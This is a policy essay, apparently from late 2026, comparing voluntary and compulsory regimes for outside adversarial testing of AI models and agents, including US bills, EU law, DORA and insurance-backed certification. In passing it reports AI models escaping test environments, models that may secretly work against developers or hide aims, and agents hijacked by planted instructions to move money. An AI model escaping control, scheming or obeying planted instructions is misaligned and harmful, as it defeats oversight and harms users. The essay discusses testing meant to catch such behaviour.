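Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" and it acknowledges that lawmakers may later want to codify its steps. A company that misses a deadline therefore breaks no law. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expects the companies to police each other. But a company that exposes a rival for skipping an audit invites scrutiny of itself. Two weeks earlier, a coalition letter published by Americans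 for Responsible Innovation (2026) had argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and that audits must be both mandatory and independent.

The government may yet do more. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials remained able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Until then, the main outside pressure on the companies is the risk of lawsuits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. A court might treat a promised audit that never happened as evidence of carelessness, though no court has yet done so.

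The accord's auditors could still run useful tests if somebody gave them a better task. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the signing, proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report their findings publicly. Apollo designed this to address the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but the method would work for almost any claim. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect development decisions.

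### Bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the bill's failure shows little about how many senators support compulsory reviews.

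Cruz had also been negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They had not settled what "reasonable" meant. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

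Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy without taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Violators would face steep daily fines. Government testers don't depend on the builder for their next contract, and they can use classified intelligence and secure computing facilities. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can replicate these resources. But every release would have to wait for one agency, whose budget and priorities may change with the administration.

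The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, explains the bill's tiers. Large developers would publish a framework for catastrophic risks and have independent auditors check every year that they had followed it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate.

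A developer with an undemanding framework could pass the annual audit every time, because the auditor only compares the developer's conduct with its own framework. The licensed assessor's job is more useful, because the assessor judges whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable. But even the assessor could work mainly from records and interviews unless the licence required test attacks. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's development if its actions threatened an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An agent that sometimes pays thieves would not meet that threshold.

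A licensed assessor chosen by the developer may still be lenient. A framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would require at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. To prevent "evaluator shopping", someone other than the developer would rate and assign evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assigning testers would guard against lenient choices better than any disclosure rule, whether the testers came from an agency or a private firm.

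### Amodei's outline

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve its own successors, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety.

Under the first element, a company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would then test the model for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and other national security threats. They would also attack the defences around the model's weights and the company's algorithmic secrets. The government could block the model's training, internal use or release after a defined administrative process, according to the summary in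 Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

This would be a real release gate, because the builder would no longer make the final decision and failure would have a consequence that shareholders would notice. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) strengthens the outline by adding that states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and that a company that had complied with the law would still be liable for the harm it caused.

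Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are too fragile because one company's retreat could endanger the public. He suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, but Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. A company that waited three months alone would give its rivals a three-month advantage, which a law would remove.

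The outline also has weak points. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that the power to block models depends on measures of capability that are still in development, and that nobody can enforce the limit until they exist. This is a serious problem for the rule on pace but a less serious one for the rule on testing, because an agency can act on a successful attack without a general scale of capability.

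Hot Air objects that the outside evaluators would come from a movement closely tied to Anthropic. Assigning testers would help here too, provided the pool included security firms and government laboratories with no such ties. Other critics think the outline is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. No testing regime can satisfy someone who believes a system should not exist, because setting a test means accepting that some result would justify release.

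None of this is close to becoming law. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will have to start again. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will then have at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway, and starting with measures popular in both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers. His list of likely early successes doesn't include compulsory adversarial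 testing by outsiders.

### State and European law

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the Act doesn't require them to involve any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the Act doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a model that tests poorly.

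New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats both laws as a foundation and proposes adding regular work with independent evaluators, which neither law requires. Both laws require companies to describe their testing, which makes a false description risky, but let them choose who does the testing.

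The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, though companies may do this testing themselves. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Most large developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, that gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign it.

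Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators assess it. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code suggests that a public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search, and that most evaluations should be given at least 20 business days.

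The code also partly protects secret test cases by barring signatories from training their models on independent evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. These terms are better than many evaluators have obtained by negotiation. However, the code does not require outsiders to write their own attacks, and the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote.

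Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to check that decision. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access, including to source code, and order the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to test models, so a model can reach the market without any official having examined it.

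The Commission may learn of problems from the companies first. OpenAI reported the July escape of its models to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although LawAI seems unsure that the Act will always require such reports. An incident like that is an obvious place for officials to begin an evaluation.

### Reaching ordinary agent companies

All these laws and bills focus on a few makers of very large models. The builder of a business agent normally rents such a model, earns far less than $500 million and uses nowhere near 10^25 operations for training. European law could bind the model's maker but leave the builder's permission rules, approval steps and tool connections untested, although those parts often determine whether a planted instruction moves money.

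Governments have mostly offered these builders advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It tells organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, name the people responsible for it and decide which actions need human approval. It also tells them to test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and calls its tools correctly, then introduce it gradually and monitor it. This advice is sound and fits agents much better than most laws on AI models do. But it is voluntary, and a builder can follow all of it without involving an outsider.

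An American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would call for guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN's description of the bill does not mention compulsory adversarial testing. The guidelines could still influence courts and buyers, who often treat a government standard as a measure of reasonable care.

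Buyers such as government departments and hospital groups can act sooner by refusing to buy any agent without a recent report from an outside attacker. Every supplier that wants the contract will then need a report. OpenAI's blueprint includes a procurement gate for frontier models. In a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the gate, like the proposed third-party audits, depends on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state. A department can't demand an approved audit until someone has decided what the audit covers and who may perform it.

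The same difficulty would arise for agents, so a buyer's contract should name the claim being tested, the attacker's powers and the minimum testing time. If it asks only for "an independent audit", suppliers will buy the cheapest document with that title. Large buyers could share one set of terms, which would let a small supplier sell to all of them after a single test.

Certification can provide shared terms for buyers who lack the staff to write their own. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Unlike most rules for ordinary businesses, it requires third parties to test an agent's resistance to attack and its use of tools, and to repeat the tests every few months. An accredited auditor also reviews the company's policies and controls. An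 agent that fails can't be certified until its builder deals with the problem, but the builder can still sell it without a certificate.

The company behind AIUC-1 links the certificate to insurance, so the builder of a certified agent can get cover for losses the agent causes. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced such a policy in early 2026. Insurers have a reason to care whether a test works, because they pay for losses from the failures it misses. They can also charge more for an agent that acts without approval, or exclude losses from actions nobody has tested.

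Insurance can only go so far in enforcing testing. Insurers have little past data for pricing these losses, and one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from hundreds of customers at once. Insurers will also care most about losses they have to cover, and nobody files a claim when an agent leaks the data of people who never find out. An organisation that writes a standard and earns money from the insurance built on it benefits when more firms qualify, so somebody without that interest should check the tests.

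### What European financial firms already do

Many European financial firms already have to pay people to try to break into their systems, although opponents of compulsory adversarial testing sometimes treat the idea as untried. The requirement comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Supervisors select banks, insurers and other financial firms whose failure would matter, and these firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years unless their supervisor changes the interval.

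First, a provider from outside the firm gathers intelligence on which criminals or hostile states are likely to attack it and how they work. The firm proposes which critical functions the test will cover, and the supervisor approves the choice. Testers then use the intelligence to attack live systems. The detailed rules of 2025 require this stage to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so the ordinary security staff respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, the testers and security staff review the attacks together, and the firm gives the supervisor its findings and a plan for repairs.

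The rule on testers is a compromise between letting firms test themselves and having outsiders write every test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves and finds no conflict of interest, but they must hire external testers for every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from outside, so a firm's own team may carry out an attack but can't decide alone which attackers to imitate. The same arrangement would be a sensible minimum for an agent builder with a good red team.

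The law also requires testers to have suitable skills, a good reputation and insurance against their own mistakes. Because the attacks involve live systems, the control team has to manage the risk of damage throughout. AI testers would have benefited from similar precautions in the summer of 2026, when models reached real organisations from several test environments.

At the end, the supervisor attests that the test followed the rules, but does not certify that the bank is secure. A successful attack leads to a repair plan rather than the bank's closure. The supervisor can follow up on the plan and use its other banking powers if needed. The detailed results remain confidential, so customers have to trust the supervisor.

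DORA shows that a legislature can require adversarial testing without specifying the attacks in law. It sets who may test, how long they have and where the threat scenarios come from, while the attacks change as criminals change their methods. DORA may already cover some AI agents, since a test could include an agent that a bank uses for a critical function such as payments.

The testing rules for banks would need changes to work as a model for agents in general. Three years between tests is too long for a system that gets a new model every few weeks. Banks also had supervisors, security teams and an established penetration-testing industry before the law, and agent builders have much less of all three. Testers at a bank look for a route to a serious failure and don't measure how often an attack works, so their results can't confirm or refute a claim about a success rate.

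The instruments differ most in the third and fifth columns of this table:

| Instrument | Who is bound | Must outsiders write attacks? | Access and publication | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No; they assess controls | By agreement; reports go to a board committee | The board committee oversees repairs; no penalty |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | Frontier developers | Outside testing compulsory; details open | Access like an employee's; sensitive material can stay private | Government may block release, training or internal use |
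| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above set sizes | Not expressly; they audit or judge a framework | Framework public; licensed assessors for the largest | Penalties; restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | No | Framework and outsiders' role published | Fines for breaking the law; release can go ahead |
| EU AI Act and code | Makers of the most capable models | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions; method open | Extensive access; summaries published where needed | Commission can order repairs, restrict sale or fine |
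| Singapore's framework | Nobody | No | Left to the organisation | No penalty |
| Purchase contract | Suppliers that want the sale | If the buyer asks | Set by the contract | No sale, or repair and re-test |
| AIUC-1 and insurance | Builders that want the certificate or cover | Yes, for certification | Set largely by contract | No certificate; higher price or no cover |
| DORA | Selected financial firms | Yes for the largest banks; at least every third test for others | Live systems; results go to the supervisor | Repair plan, which the supervisor can enforce |

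No scheme yet combines the four features that would suit risky agents best: a legal duty that depends on what an agent can do, attacks by outsiders, a public result and a power to stop the release. The EU has the strongest sanctions, and DORA has the clearest duty to test by attack. AIUC-1 is aimed at the right products but is voluntary.

### Objections to compulsion

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. The charge has some basis. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two qualified teams could reach different conclusions about whether a model has hidden aims, and neither could prove the other wrong. A law that made release depend on such a judgement would give an official or evaluator great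 power to act on weak evidence.

This criticism applies less to tests of agent hijacking, because a second team can repeat a successful attack. When testing methods are immature, a pass is much less reliable than a repeatable failure. A law could therefore allow a confirmed attack to hold back a release without treating a pass as proof of safety. For broad claims about catastrophic risk, it could require outsiders to publish their reasoning and leave the decision to an accountable official.

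Making outside testing compulsory could slow research on testing methods if the law prescribed a list of tests. Builders would train their agents on the listed tests, and testers would have little reason to devise new ones. Rules about testers, time and access, like DORA's, allow methods to improve.

The shortage of testers is a harder problem. Suppose 40 organisations worldwide could each supply two teams, and every test took 20 business days. They could complete about 1,000 tests in a year of 250 working days. If approvals lasted six months and each required a first test and a re-test, every agent would need four tests a year, so the teams could cover about 250 agents. These are rough assumptions, but even four times the capacity would not cover every business agent on sale.

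A universal rule would therefore create either long waits for testing or a market for one-day inspections. amuse opens his critique by imagining a system of bridge inspections in which only three firms qualify, every appointment takes nine months and rejected engineers never learn why. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office review the assessor market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year, which would reveal a shortage of assessors but not end it.

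Demand would attract more testers, much as financial regulation helped support specialist red teams, but training them takes years. In the meantime, lawmakers could begin by requiring outside tests only for agents that can make payments, delete records or send confidential data without approval. Builders of other agents could run their own tests and publish them. The EU code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable at the start, but it should become harder to use as the market grows, or companies will have a reason not to look hard for one.

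Small firms would find the fee and the delay harder to bear than large ones. Most proposals address this with size thresholds. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties begin at a much higher level. These thresholds address the claim that frontier laws would crush a start-up, though amuse worries that a new laboratory could still run out of money while waiting for one of the few assessors.

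A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its agent is. A firm of ten people can sell an agent that controls the bank accounts of 1,000 customers. If the law exempts that firm, its customers bear the cost instead when money goes missing. A threshold based on the agent's powers would be fairer, and a small builder could then reduce its costs by removing a power or adding an approval step. DORA offers another saving by allowing pooled tests, in which several financial firms that rely on the same technology supplier take part in one test. Business customers of the same agent could also share a test, as long as each checked the settings it had changed.

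Compulsory testing would also create many reports that explain how to attack working products. Hiding them all would protect customers from thieves, but it would also protect builders from embarrassment. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It argues that evaluators can instead see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only if the evaluators control those conclusions.

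A law for agents could require builders to publish what the invoice firm's contract allowed and the state of any repairs, while restricting the attack texts to the builder and a regulator. Any central store of attacks would attract thieves, so testers should keep only the copies they need. The risk of leaks justifies restricting details, but it is a weak reason to skip the test, because criminals can look for the same flaws without permission.

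The most troubling objection is that certificates may shift blame without reducing risk. A builder that has paid for a certificate can tell injured customers that it followed the rules, and the certifier can say that it never promised the product was safe. Something like this happened with breast implants from the French company PIP, which filled many of them with industrial silicone even though the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to examine the devices, make surprise visits or read the manufacturer's business records, although it had to act on evidence that something was wrong.

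PIP's certifier had reviewed a system of controls, which is also the auditors' job under the White House accord. Requiring testers to attack the product itself would make this kind of failure less likely, because they would have to handle what the company sells and not only its paperwork. Companies would still be tempted to buy an easy test, so the law would also need to specify who assigns the tester and when approval expires.

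Existing liability rules should also remain in place. Under Amodei's outline, someone harmed by a product could still bring a claim against its builder, even if the builder had passed every required test. Courts could consider a pass as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. Testers should also be liable if they conceal a failure or report attacks they never ran, but not for every flaw they honestly miss. Otherwise, the few competent testers would refuse the riskiest agents, which most need their scrutiny.
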